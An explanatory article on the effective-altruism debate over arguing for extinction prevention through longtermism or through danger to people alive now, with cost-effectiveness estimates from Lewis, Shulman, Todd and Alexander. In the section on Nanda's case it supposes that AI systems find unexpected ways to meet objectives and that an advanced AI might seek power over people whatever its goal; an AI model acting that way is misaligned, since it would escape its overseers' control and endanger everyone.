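# Longtermism or plain existential risk: the debate over how to argue for preventing catastrophe

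## What longtermism and existential risk mean

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat the welfare of future generations as one of their most important moral concerns. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or by permanent collapse or lock-in. Most longtermists have made existential risk their main practical concern. Since 2021, people who work to prevent human extinction have disagreed about how to argue for that work. Some start from the value of the long future that extinction would cut off, while others prefer to start from the danger extinction poses to everyone now alive.

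Many of the people in this dispute belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. One of its founders, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, described his own path in Publishers Weekly's *Future People Count* (2022). He began by giving over 10% of his income to global health charities, founded Giving What We Can to encourage others to donate, and co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers. He later came to think that improving the lives of future generations was one of the best ways to do good, and spent two years writing a book about it, *What We Owe the Future*.

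Effective altruists also practise cause prioritisation, which means ranking problems by how much good an extra dollar or hour spent on each would do. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, but to prioritise preventing it, effective altruists would need to show that a dollar spent on this does more good than a dollar spent on malaria nets, which is much harder.

### The terms

MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that "positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority". Strong longtermism holds that protecting the interests of future generations should be *the* key moral priority, ahead of all others. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, call the milder view "weak longtermism". A person can hold it while giving most of her money to help people alive today.

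Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define the strong view more exactly. They count everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now, as "the far future". They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society or a donor should spend money, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. This claim is comparative, and they do not think the good people can do in the near term is small.

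Existential risk covers more than extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives other examples, including a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently reduces the population the Earth can support. A global catastrophic risk (GCR) is a risk of an event that kills a large part of humanity, whether or not humanity later recovers, though sources set different thresholds for "large". The two categories overlap but are not the same. If a war killed half the world's population and the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. A permanent world dictatorship might be existential even if it came to power with few deaths.

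### The standard argument

Schmidt and Barrett set out the usual case for longtermism in three steps.

1. Future people matter morally.
2. There could be very many of them.
3. Some things people do now can predictably change whether they live, or how well.

The case for longtermism starts with the claim that future joy and pain should not be discounted the way future money is. Economists discount future money partly because people expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will do less for them. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) imagine a choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years, with no other consequences. They think it is clear that one should save the two.

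The same three philosophers estimate the number of future people as an expected value, multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so 100 quadrillion people would live in that time, and 0.1% of that is 100 trillion, or more than 10,000 for each person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill, who also allow for settlement of space and for conscious digital beings, think any reasonable estimate is at least 10<sup>24</sup>.

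These figures depend on the risk of extinction as well as the size of the planet. Schmidt and Barrett point out that if the risk stays high year after year, humanity will probably be gone within a few thousand years whatever anyone does this century. The larger totals therefore assume some chance of existential security, a state in which existential risk is permanently low. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that humanity will last as long as those totals require, and suggests thinking mainly about people in the next few thousand years.

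Critics most strongly challenge the claim that anyone can predictably change the far future. Most effects of most actions are impossible to foresee after a few decades. Greaves and colleagues respond by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy green, which rolls unpredictably but stays put if it drops into a hole. Extinction would be similarly lasting, since the chance that humanity would evolve a second time is tiny. Lowering the chance of extinction this century therefore has effects that do not fade. People might also be able to influence other lasting conditions. Longtermists use the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how good the future is, given that humanity survives.

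Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, tested this reply with two simple models in which it gets harder to make a predictable difference the further ahead one looks. He found that the case for longtermism looks robust if one simply maximises expected value and is willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Without that willingness, the case may depend on empirical assumptions that are plausible but far from obvious.

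An asteroid defence shows how the steps combine. Greaves and colleagues use an estimate that a $20 billion system could halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, that reduction is worth 50 million lives, at $400 each. Among the eight billion people now alive, the same system would save at most 4,000, at $5 million each.

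But the estimate of how far a project lowers the risk can change the answer just as much as the number of future people. Greaves and MacAskill used much more cautious assumptions about asteroids in their own paper. With the same 100 trillion future people, they found that detecting the remaining large asteroids costs over $3 million per life saved, while malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. Spending on pandemics also comes out slightly behind the nets. Work on the safety of artificial intelligence comes out far ahead, though they say no hard quantitative evidence exists for the figures behind that result. On their larger estimates of the future population, all three projects easily beat the nets. So even people who agree that future people matter fully still have to argue about which existential risks deserve the money.

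### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he thought most people would say the reverse. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would be a fraction of a second.

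The arithmetic in the table shows what his judgement rests on. It assumes that the world has eight billion people, that the surviving 1% would recover fully, and that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death. The figure of 100 billion comes from ten more centuries with ten billion people in each.

| Lives lost, in billions | Counting only people alive now | Adding 100 billion future people | Adding 100 trillion future people |
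|---|---|---|---|
| From peace to the 99% war | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| From the 99% war to the total war | 0.08 | 100.08 | 100,000.08 |
| Size of the lower gap relative to the upper | 1/99 | about 13 times | about 12,600 times |

If only living people count, killing the last 1% of humanity adds a loss about a hundredth as large as killing the first 99%. If future people also count, killing the last 1% is by far the greater loss. It can be the greater loss even if humanity's future would be much shorter than a billion years. The two losses are equal once the second includes 7.84 billion future people, and Greaves and colleagues expect more than ten billion births in this century alone. The comparison depends mostly on whether people who do not yet exist count at all.

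The difference depends partly on assuming that the survivors recover fully. If the 80 million survivors never rebuilt, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and much of the difference would disappear.

Parfit thought people could share his view whether or not they valued the sum of happiness. He expected classical utilitarians to mourn the happiness lost. He expected others, who see little value in that sum and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, to mourn the achievements that would never happen.

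### Person-affecting views

A serious moral position leads to something close to the "only people alive now" column, even though the column may look short-sighted. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself a gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's formula that we are in favour of "making people happy" but "neutral" about "making happy people". Extinction is terrible for everyone alive because it kills them, but on this view the absence of the trillions who never come to exist is not bad for anyone.

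The opposing position, the total view, ranks outcomes by their total well-being, regardless of who has it. On this view, extinction is a loss on the scale shown in the right-hand column, provided that future lives are good on the whole.

Both person-affecting views and the total view have implications that are hard to accept. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive children, and so changes who is born. Suppose a government uses up a natural resource and people two centuries later live much worse as a result. Under a more careful policy, those particular people would never have been born. If their lives are still worth living, the wasteful policy was bad for none of them, and a strict person-affecting view gives no reason to call it wrong. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. The total view avoids it but implies that an enormous population with lives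 barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and in *Reasons and Persons* he did not find a theory that avoided both problems.

Person-affecting views differ from present-focused views, which count only, or almost only, people alive now. Some writers call the present-focused view neartermism or short-termism. Take a child who will be born next year whatever anyone does. Poisoned water would be bad for her, so a person-affecting philosopher can object to the poisoning on her behalf, but a strictly present-focused one cannot. People can also focus on the present without any theory about who counts, because they doubt that anyone can steer the far future.

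Greaves and colleagues concede that on a person-affecting view extinction "would not be so bad", and that on some such views it might even be good. They maintain that people with these views should still be strong longtermists, because present choices about artificial intelligence could determine how well later people live, as well as whether they live. This reply seems strongest for futures full of lives not worth living, since those lives are bad for the people who have them. Where future lives would only be worse than they might have been, the nonidentity problem arises again.

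### What "long-term" describes

The "long-term" in longtermism refers to how long an event's effects last, though newcomers often take it to mean that the event itself is in the distant future. If an engineered pandemic killed everyone ten years from now, the effect would be permanent, so a longtermist has good reason to work on preventing it today. Few longtermists would give high priority to a leak from a nuclear waste store 5,000 years from now that made one village ill, because its effect would be small.

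So a catastrophe that could happen within ten years can still be a longtermist concern, and its nearness is no objection to longtermism. A longtermist and someone focused on the present can fear the same pandemic in the same year but disagree about how much would be lost.

The term "existential risk" is also confusing. It sounds like "extinction", and people inside the movement often use it that way, but its definition refers to humanity's long-term *potential*. Greaves observes that when people call an event an existential catastrophe, they are thinking mainly of its effects across the whole future rather than the harm in the event itself. A campaigner who talks about "existential risk" instead of "longtermism" is therefore still referring to the far future. To leave it out, she would have to say something like "this could kill everyone alive", which is what many of those who favour the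 change of wording have in mind.

### Three questions

People on both sides of this dispute have often answered one question while their opponents were asking another.

Surveys and experiments can measure which argument persuades more people. The answer depends on the audience, and even a sound argument may fail to persuade listeners or may make them distrust the speaker.

The argument that "you and your family could die" may persuade a whole audience without showing that the next dollar should go to preventing extinction rather than to malaria nets. Showing that requires estimates of how large the risk is and how much a dollar would reduce it, as well as a view about whose lives count.

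Leaving out future people may change how other causes rank, even if preventing extinction stays near the top. In the left-hand column of Parfit's table, a war that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, so someone with a present-focused view has little reason to prioritise preventing the total war over preventing the lesser one. They also have hardly any reason to spend money on preventing a dictatorship that would take power two hundred years from now.

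## Before 2022: reasons to prevent catastrophe that leave out the far future

Arguments for preventing extinction that do not depend on the far future go back at least to 2004, when Richard Posner, a US federal judge who applied economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Baum (2015) reports in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that Posner argued some measures against extinction are worth taking even if only the present generation and the next one count. This view counts one more generation than a strictly present-focused view, but it excludes nearly all of the 100 trillion future people in the longtermist estimate.

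Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) also compared costs with benefits, but it counted future people, and Baum lists it among the papers that argue from the far future. Matheny priced the same $20 billion asteroid defence that Greaves and colleagues later used. He assumed that humanity, if it survived, would number ten billion for another 1.6 million years, so the defence would cost $2.50 per year of life saved. If humanity were bound to die out within 1,000 years anyway, the cost would be $4,000, still well below the $100,000 or more that American health programmes often spend. Counting only the remaining years of people alive today raises the cost to about $150,000, which is no longer cheap by that comparison.

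### What people will act on

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, thought the far-future argument was sound but doubted that most people would act on it. One study he cited found that people discounted lives saved 100 years from now at 8% a year, which means they valued one life today as much as about 2,200 lives a century later. In another, people thought humanity should plan mainly for about the next 20 years. Baum admitted that this evidence was indirect, since neither study tested how people respond to the far-future argument.

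He looked for other reasons to act on eight categories of catastrophe, from pandemics to encounters with extraterrestrials. Nearly all of the catastrophes could happen soon. The exceptions include the slow warming of the Sun and the danger from radio messages sent to very distant stars. Many precautions also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe. Better public health systems help against ordinary outbreaks, and energy-efficient buildings often save their owners money, so someone who has never worried about a global catastrophe can support both.

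Other precautions require sacrifices too large to justify in this way. A country could permanently blockade its islands against infection, or give up artificial intelligence and biotechnology along with their benefits. Baum thinks only the far future may justify such sacrifices. He judges that measures people already have reason to take could remove a large part of the total risk, probably the large majority. But he doesn't assign probabilities to his eight categories, and he says they still need to be measured.

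### Lewis's estimate

Baum mainly asked what would motivate people. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, asked how much good reducing existential risk does on a person-affecting view. He had often encountered the idea that existential risk matters only if the total view is true, and as far as he knew, nobody had done the calculation. His has three steps.

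1. About 7.6 billion people were alive, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in all.
2. The chance of extinction is 1% over the century, spread evenly, so it is one in 10,000 each year.
3. Spending $1 billion in a year lowers that year's risk by a hundredth of itself, which is a reduction of one in a million.

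Multiplying these figures gives about 247,000 expected years of life for $1 billion, or roughly $4,000 each. But Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers, and his average was $9,200 per year of life, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. The average is higher because a year of life is extremely expensive in cases where the money achieves very little. At 32.5 years per person, $9,200 a year comes to about $300,000 per life.

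Lewis called preventing catastrophe a good buy even without counting the far future, but probably not the best one. It compares well with extra health spending in rich countries and badly with the best global health programmes. He reasonably thought people should be suspicious if it had come out best, since most of its supporters had chosen the cause for its effect on the far future.

Changing the shape of the ranges can double or halve the estimate, which applies only to money spent in 2018 on the risk in 2018. If only people alive in 2018 count, the same billion spent in 2028 buys less, because some of them will have died. Lewis also thought the risk was plausibly lower in 2018 than it would be later, which makes the work an even worse buy for someone who counts only people already alive. A late catastrophe matters much more on person-affecting views that also count people who will be born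 whatever anyone does.

Lewis thought his result should also interest people who are unsure about population ethics. Doubts about the total view weaken the case for preventing extinction less if it is second-best on person-affecting views than if it is worthless on them.

### Duties to the past, and other grounds

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the most space to humanity's long-term potential, but he also offered several other reasons for concern. The simplest is that an existential catastrophe could kill everyone now alive.

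He also argues from the past. In 1790 the statesman Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. *Ethics of existential risk*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, cites Burke alongside Ord. People alive today inherited their languages, sciences and institutions from earlier generations, whom they cannot repay, so they can only pass the inheritance on. If humanity ended, the projects the dead began would end too, and nobody could put right the wrongs of the past.

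Ord also argues from character. He thinks of humanity as a single person, who lacks prudence and patience when they risk their whole future for small gains now. He adds that if Earth has the only intelligent life in the universe, human extinction may leave nobody anywhere who can understand or appreciate the universe.

A duty to the dead gives a reason to agree with Parfit that a war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed 99%, because 80 million survivors could still carry on what earlier generations began. Someone who feels this duty can agree with him without knowing how many people might live in the future or believing that creating happy people is good. But the duty does not determine how much she should spend on preventing extinction. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books complained that Ord had not fully explained why humanity's eventual disappearance should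 matter to people now, and asked how much they should be willing to sacrifice to prevent it.

People with unusual values can also have reasons to prevent catastrophe. In *Existential risk as common cause*, the forum user technicalities (2018) imagined someone who believed that only art made life worth living. That person should also pay attention to ways the world might end, because extinction would leave nobody to enjoy art. The writer was 70% confident in the general argument and described it as an old one whose source they could not find.

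Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was convinced that existential risks deserve much more work because they are large and few people work on them. But he was unsure of a premise that longtermists use to reach the same conclusion, that one more person coming into existence and living well is worth as much as preventing a death. Even if an extra life were worth only a thousandth as much as preventing a death, 100 trillion future people would still outweigh everyone now alive by about twelve to one. If extra lives were worth nothing, the case would have to rest on the size of the risk to people alive now and the small amount of work going into reducing it.

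### Shulman's interview

Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed catastrophic risks and the moral importance of future generations with GiveWell's staff in 2013 (GiveWell, *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013*, 2013). In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued for existential risk work without appealing to the importance of future generations (*Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work*, 2021).

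His calculation uses the value of a statistical life, the amount a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Economists derive it from what people pay to reduce small risks. According to 80,000 Hours, US agencies would spend up to $4 million to save one American. There were about 330 million Americans, so saving all of them would be worth roughly $1,300 trillion.

That sum is more than fifty times what the American economy produced in a year, so nobody could spend it, but it is useful for pricing small reductions in risk. Shulman took Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the next century, which makes the expected loss about $220 trillion. Cutting the risk by a hundredth, from about 16.7% to 16.5%, would then be worth $2.2 trillion in American lives alone. He thought well-chosen spending could achieve this for far less, with benefits probably more than 1,000 times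 the cost.

Ord's one-in-six estimate also covers existential catastrophes that many people would survive, so using it for extinction somewhat overstates the expected deaths. But with a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the conclusion could hold even if the error were much larger. In 2023, Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley developed this reasoning into a detailed case addressed to governments.

The odds are better known for asteroids. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens in about one century in a million, and that the ruin of civilisation would probably cost more than one year of GDP. World output was then around $100 trillion a year, so removing the risk for a century would be worth at least $100 million. 80,000 Hours says this kind of argument helped NASA win funding to search for dangerous asteroids, and names Posner, the economist Larry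 Summers and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein among the argument's supporters.

Shulman argues that governments have left cheap opportunities to prevent catastrophe unused, despite the clear case for taking them, because rare disasters seldom matter in politics. After a massive flood, governments spend more on flood defences for a few years, but spending falls as memories fade, although the chance of a flood has not changed. Voters also find it hard to tell whether officials have prepared well for something that has not happened. He thinks the same weaknesses left countries unready for COVID-19, which by the interview's estimate had caused more than 15 million excess deaths and cost well over $10 trillion. He expects these weaknesses to do more harm with threats that nobody has faced before, such as engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence.

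Shulman also said that strong longtermism did not excite him, and his case barely relies on it. 80,000 Hours describes the key reason to make existential risk a top priority as "factual, not philosophical". The relevant facts are that a disaster killing billions of living people is alarmingly likely and that people can make it less likely at a reasonable price. The argument depends on both claims, but anyone who accepts them has a strong reason to act before settling whether the far future outweighs everything else.

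### A government's test and a donor's choice

A government's cost-benefit test shows whether a project is worth more than it costs, but a donor who wants to do the most good needs to know whether the same money would do more elsewhere. Almost any project that saves American lives for less than $4 million each passes the government's test, while a donor can save lives in poor countries for a few thousand dollars each.

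Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, compared the two standards in a newsletter in autumn 2021. He estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would pass an American cost-benefit test if it cost less than $16.5 trillion, but would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities only if it cost less than $234 billion. He later quoted the newsletter in a comment on the forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*.

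The lower limit, $234 billion, counts everyone in the world. One per cent of 7.8 billion people is 78 million expected lives, so the limit comes to $3,000 per life. At $16.5 trillion, saving the same lives would cost about $212,000 each. A project whose cost per life falls between those two figures could be a good use of American taxes but a much worse use of a donation than malaria nets.

Shulman's interview therefore does not show that passing the government's test is enough reason for a donor to choose existential risk. His more optimistic claim about costs could give a donor enough reason, if it is right. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 implies that lowering the risk by 1% of its current level would cost about $2.2 billion. The table compares this with the other estimates, using the central inputs for Lewis and counting everyone alive at the time.

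| Estimate | Risk this century | Assumed cost of reducing it | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 1% | $100 billion for a hundredth of the risk | about $130,000 |
| Shulman, at 1,000 to 1 | one in six | $2.2 billion for a hundredth of the risk | about $170 |
| Todd, next percentage point | 16% | $10 billion | about $130 |
| Todd, the point after that | 15% | $100 billion or more | $1,300 or more |

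Lewis's and Shulman's estimates differ nearly 800-fold because Shulman's uses a risk about 17 times higher and a price about 45 times lower. None of the gap comes from disagreement about whether future people count. At Lewis's average of $300,000 per life, the work might not pass even a government's test. Americans are about one in 23 of the world's people, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would be paying around $7 million for each American life saved.

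All four costs are also too low for a donor who cares only about people alive now. They are calculated as if everyone alive at the start of the century-long period were a potential victim, though many would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the period.

Todd also pointed out in his comment that the cheapest opportunities run out. He estimated that less than $300 million a year was going to the top priorities for reducing existential risk, so the next few billion might do a great deal. But he thought total spending over the coming decades could plausibly exceed $100 billion, and a new donation adds to whatever others are going to spend. He concluded that reducing existential risk could compete for top priority even if only the present generation counts, though it wasn't clearly first, and that giving longtermism moderate weight would be enough to put it first. By August 2022,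 effective altruists were openly disputing whether it was a better use of money than malaria nets without that weight.

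## February to August 2022: the proposal to lead with the danger to people alive now

Todd's newsletter was about where a donor's money would do the most good. A few months later Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, asked what effective altruists should say to a newcomer. He gave his answer on his blog on 11 February 2022, under the title "Simplify EA Pitches to 'Holy Shit, X-Risk'". Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, made two claims that he thought were enough to justify most of what the movement wanted people to do:

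1. AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime.
2. Biological threats, such as an engineered pandemic, have at least a 0.1% chance of causing it.

He thought most pitches needed at least one of these claims. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 8 million.

Nanda was himself the kind of person he hoped to recruit. He worked full time on reducing the risk from AI and expected that work to be most of the good he would do in his life. But he was highly sceptical of the total view, had some sympathy for person-affecting views, and cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future. He didn't really consider himself a longtermist, and he thought this made basically no difference to what he should do.

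Nanda objected to how the movement introduced itself. Its talks and "fellowships" (reading groups for newcomers) often covered strong longtermism, the equal value of future people, and "astronomical waste", an argument from the enormous number of people who could one day live across space. He had enjoyed some of these debates but thought they made the introductions much less effective.

### Nanda's case for 1% and 0.1%

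Nanda began his case for the first claim with the human brain. Evolution produced it under severe constraints, since a brain uses a lot of energy and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. He thought engineers could plausibly do better and saw no reason why machine intelligence should stop at the human level. People might then be in the position of gorillas, which survive mostly because humans want them to.

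Building such a machine safely would be difficult. AI systems often find unexpected ways to achieve an objective, and the right objective is hard to specify. Nanda worried most about a system that could make and carry out plans, understood how to gain power over people, and exceeded them at important tasks. Such a system might have reason to seek power whatever its goal was. He didn't think the argument was obviously correct, but he found it plausible enough to accept a 1% chance of extinction. His own estimate was 10–20%, so someone who thought it ten times too high could still accept the 1% figure.

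The claim also depended on advanced AI arriving during his lifetime. He thought there was a good chance that language models would reach human-level intelligence as they grew. If they didn't, researchers would still have time to try something else, because the field was less than 70 years old and an approach usually lasted 10 to 30 years.

Nanda began his case for the second claim with COVID-19, which would have been far worse if it had killed about 30% of those infected, as smallpox does. Some laboratories were already trying to breed bird flu that could spread between people, and not every company that makes DNA to order would refuse to print smallpox. Nanda wasn't sure that any disease could kill everyone, but he thought one that killed 99% of people might lead to extinction. He had thought much less about biology than about AI, and offered 0.1% as a reasonable lower bound. He gave no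 higher estimate, so this claim had less room for error.

He admitted that extinction is a very high bar, because it means killing everyone, including Australian farmers, submarine crews and people in bunkers. His arguments were much stronger for the claim that a catastrophe might kill almost everyone, or that civilisation might collapse for a time. A longtermist would care a great deal about the difference, but he cared less.

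He also thought newcomers were right to be sceptical of such strange claims. If they looked into the arguments and still rejected both claims, the moral philosophy he wanted to leave out might become much more important to them. But he thought they should then disagree with how the movement was using most of its resources.

Nanda also worried that people who joined because of AI or pandemics might never learn to compare causes. If early effective altruists had recruited people only to fight global poverty, the movement might never have taken up longtermism. A movement recruited to work on AI and pandemics might likewise miss the next important cause. He accepted this risk in introductory material, as long as newcomers learned about cause prioritisation later.

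Nanda added the caveat that someone could accept both claims and still justifiably think that climate change, global poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem. A commenter replied that this undermined his conclusion, because if extinction ranks first only for people who accept longtermism, and is otherwise one of several very important problems, then longtermism has large implications for what people should do. Nanda answered that he very rarely met anyone who agreed with him about the size of the risks but had different priorities. His experience is some evidence about how people choose causes, but it doesn't show that their reasoning is sound.

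Other commenters pointed out that he hadn't argued that anyone could reduce the risks. Many people in AI safety doubted that most of the field's research was helping, and some thought careless work could make things worse. Nanda called the objection fair. He guessed that the movement's combined efforts could cut AI risk by a tenth, which would save 8 million expected lives if the risk was 1%. Even the shortest version of his case therefore needs at least one more claim, that people can reduce the risks, and sceptics may find it as hard to accept as the first two.

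### How many strange ideas a listener will accept

Nanda wanted to keep the case short because a listener may disagree with any extra claim. In the comments, he compared this to a budget and argued that if a speaker can convince someone of only one strange idea, it should be the size of the risk. Most people who accept that will agree with most of what effective altruists recommend, while people who accept only the moral claim will reject much of it.

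Nanda thought newcomers differed in how easily they could be convinced of longtermism and in how easily they could be convinced of existential risk. These traits overlap, but not completely. Suppose 30 out of 100 newcomers could accept longtermism and 30 could accept existential risk. If they are the same 30 people, a pitch that requires both ideas loses nobody. If the traits are unrelated, only nine people could accept both, so the pitch loses 21 of the 30 who would have worked on existential risk. He had no measurements to show which case was closer to the truth.

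The model is an argument against pitches that require both ideas, but not against offering longtermism as one reason among others. Nanda was happy for people to use longtermism with audiences it might appeal to. He mainly wanted to avoid giving the impression that anyone who rejects longtermism should also reject work on existential risk.

One commenter doubted that people have a fixed budget for strange ideas, since accepting one can make them more willing to consider another. For example, someone who becomes convinced that the far future matters has a new reason to find out whether humanity might go extinct. The commenter also pointed out that the basic case for longtermism takes only a couple of sentences, while Nanda's case for AI risk took more than a page.

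Nanda replied that people judge a moral claim partly by what it would require of them, and find it easier to accept once they can see something useful to do. The commenter had seen this in newcomers, who agreed that the future matters and then asked whether anyone could do anything about it. The commenter suggested that courses should perhaps teach existential risk first and longtermism afterwards.

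They also discussed how much a longtermist would lose if people joined without accepting longtermism. Such recruits might work on disasters in general instead of concentrating on extinction, which Nanda guessed would be 3 to 30 times less efficient by a longtermist's standards. The commenter replied that, if so, a week of reading with a decent chance of making people ten times more effective was well worth keeping.

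Nanda agreed, at least from a longtermist's point of view. He said he would be happy if courses kept some material on longtermism but put it after existential risk, and made clear that people could work on existential risk without accepting longtermism. This is a milder proposal than his title suggests. He still disliked longtermism as an introduction, and in a later comment on the forum post *We should say more than x-risk is high* he called it "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary".

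### "You and everyone you know"

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made much the same argument as Nanda on the EA Forum on 6 April 2022. He had read Nanda's post without realising how similar it was to his own, and he apologised for "accidentally plagiarizing him" when a commenter pointed this out. Nanda was pleased that more people were making the argument.

Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, began with the movement's branding, noting that two of its funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, had "future" in their names and that MacAskill's book was about to come out. He found longtermism interesting as a philosophy but worried that it rarely helped as a brand and might do harm.

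Alexander used AI as his main example. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 10% chance by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2052, of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He thought that first asking people to care equally about their descendants in the year 30,000 was an inefficient way to make them worry about something that might kill them much sooner, even if they could eventually be persuaded to care.

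Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive, but Alexander's warning also depends on how likely that AI is to kill people. If that chance were 10%, for example, her forecast would imply a 5% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2052 and then kills people. One commenter who wasn't convinced of either the timing or the danger said it was hard to persuade people at parties of them "without sounding a little nuts".

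Alexander made the same point about pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the projects longtermist funds supported in these areas aimed to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. He thought talking about existential risk would also protect the movement from the charge that it neglected people suffering now, and would direct objections to whether everyone was really likely to die soon, which he considered the most important question. But he still thought philosophers who were motivated by longtermism should say so.

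### Alexander's two sums

Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would rarely make different choices. He could think of a few exceptions. A longtermist might pay to raise economic growth by 0.01 percentage points a year, which would make the world only about 1% richer after a century but about 10% richer after a thousand years. Longtermists might also try to improve a society's values gradually. But he seldom saw them do either unless it had effects sooner. Most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within a century, so they were planning for the same hundred years as everyone else.

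Alexander made up a choice on which the two views would differ. One option would certainly save 1 billion people from poverty. The other would have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people then alive. He assumed that poverty is 10% as bad as death, so saving 1 billion people from it is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths. A 1% chance of saving 10 billion people is worth the same, so someone who counts only living people might be indifferent between the two options.

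A longtermist would also count the people who would never be born because of the war. If there would otherwise be 100 trillion future people, as Greaves and colleagues estimate, a 1% chance of preventing the war is worth about 1 trillion lives, or 10,000 times as much as ending the poverty.

Alexander said he had included the certain rescue of a billion people only to make the two views disagree, and that such an option almost never exists in real life. But the views can disagree without such a large rescue. With the same 100 trillion future people, they disagree whenever helping the poor does between one and 10,000 times as much good for living people as preventing extinction would. Because that range is so wide, Alexander's claim that the views rarely disagree can be true only if preventing extinction is also the better choice for living people in most of the decisions that effective altruists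 face.

His second sum deals with this. If 7 billion people are alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 expected lives. He estimated that charities like those GiveWell recommends could save as many for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. In Astral Codex Ten's *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions*, he cited an estimate of $5,000 to save a life, which would raise the total to $35 million. Either way, a donor who counts only living people should choose existential risk only if the same money reduces it by more than one in a million.

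Alexander thought it probably would, by a lot. He doubted that anyone could reliably calculate such a small reduction, but he didn't think longtermists were asking for $30 million to achieve so little. Todd had earlier guessed that the next percentage point of risk reduction would cost $10 billion, which comes to $1 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, a thirtieth of Alexander's break-even price. Lewis had assumed that the same one-in-a-million reduction would cost $1 billion, about 33 times Alexander's figure. The two views would usually agree at Todd's price but often disagree at Lewis's.

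One commenter thought $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction in risk was not totally implausible. The commenter said a donor who is pessimistic about changing the world might not find that price attractive, but would have a very strong reason to pay it if future people counted. Others listed projects they thought only a longtermist would fund, including refuges for pandemic survivors.

### Small numbers and fatalism

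Many replies to Alexander questioned whether "you and everyone you know" would persuade more people. One commenter, who often talked to new members of the movement, had found it much easier to get people to take the basic ideas of longtermism seriously than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. These reactions sometimes reversed with more thought, because longtermism leads to some strange conclusions, while AI looks more frightening to people who have read what experts say about it. The commenter recommended being open about both the philosophy and the forecasts.

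Others had the opposite experience. One had met many university students and organisers with serious reservations about longtermism as a philosophy, but none with reservations about trying to stop billions of people dying this century. A newcomer who had just finished an eight-week course told Nanda that they had struggled with longtermism, and that their doubts about the total view had made them question how much they identified with effective altruism. Nanda suspected that some self-described longtermists were unsure about longtermism and were following what they thought was the movement's consensus.

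It is hard to learn much from these stories, because people who had joined through the usual introductions were the most likely to have found those introductions convincing, and those who had been put off were rarely around to comment. MacAskill, who also replied to Alexander, cited some early message tests and thought it was easy to guess wrong about which ideas would catch on.

Another problem, one commenter observed, was that many people treat 1% as zero. The commenter gave the example of COVID-19. The average person had about a 1% chance of dying of it, by the commenter's estimate, yet about a third of the population didn't seem to care. The commenter added that explaining why a 1% risk matters can sound a lot like explaining longtermism.

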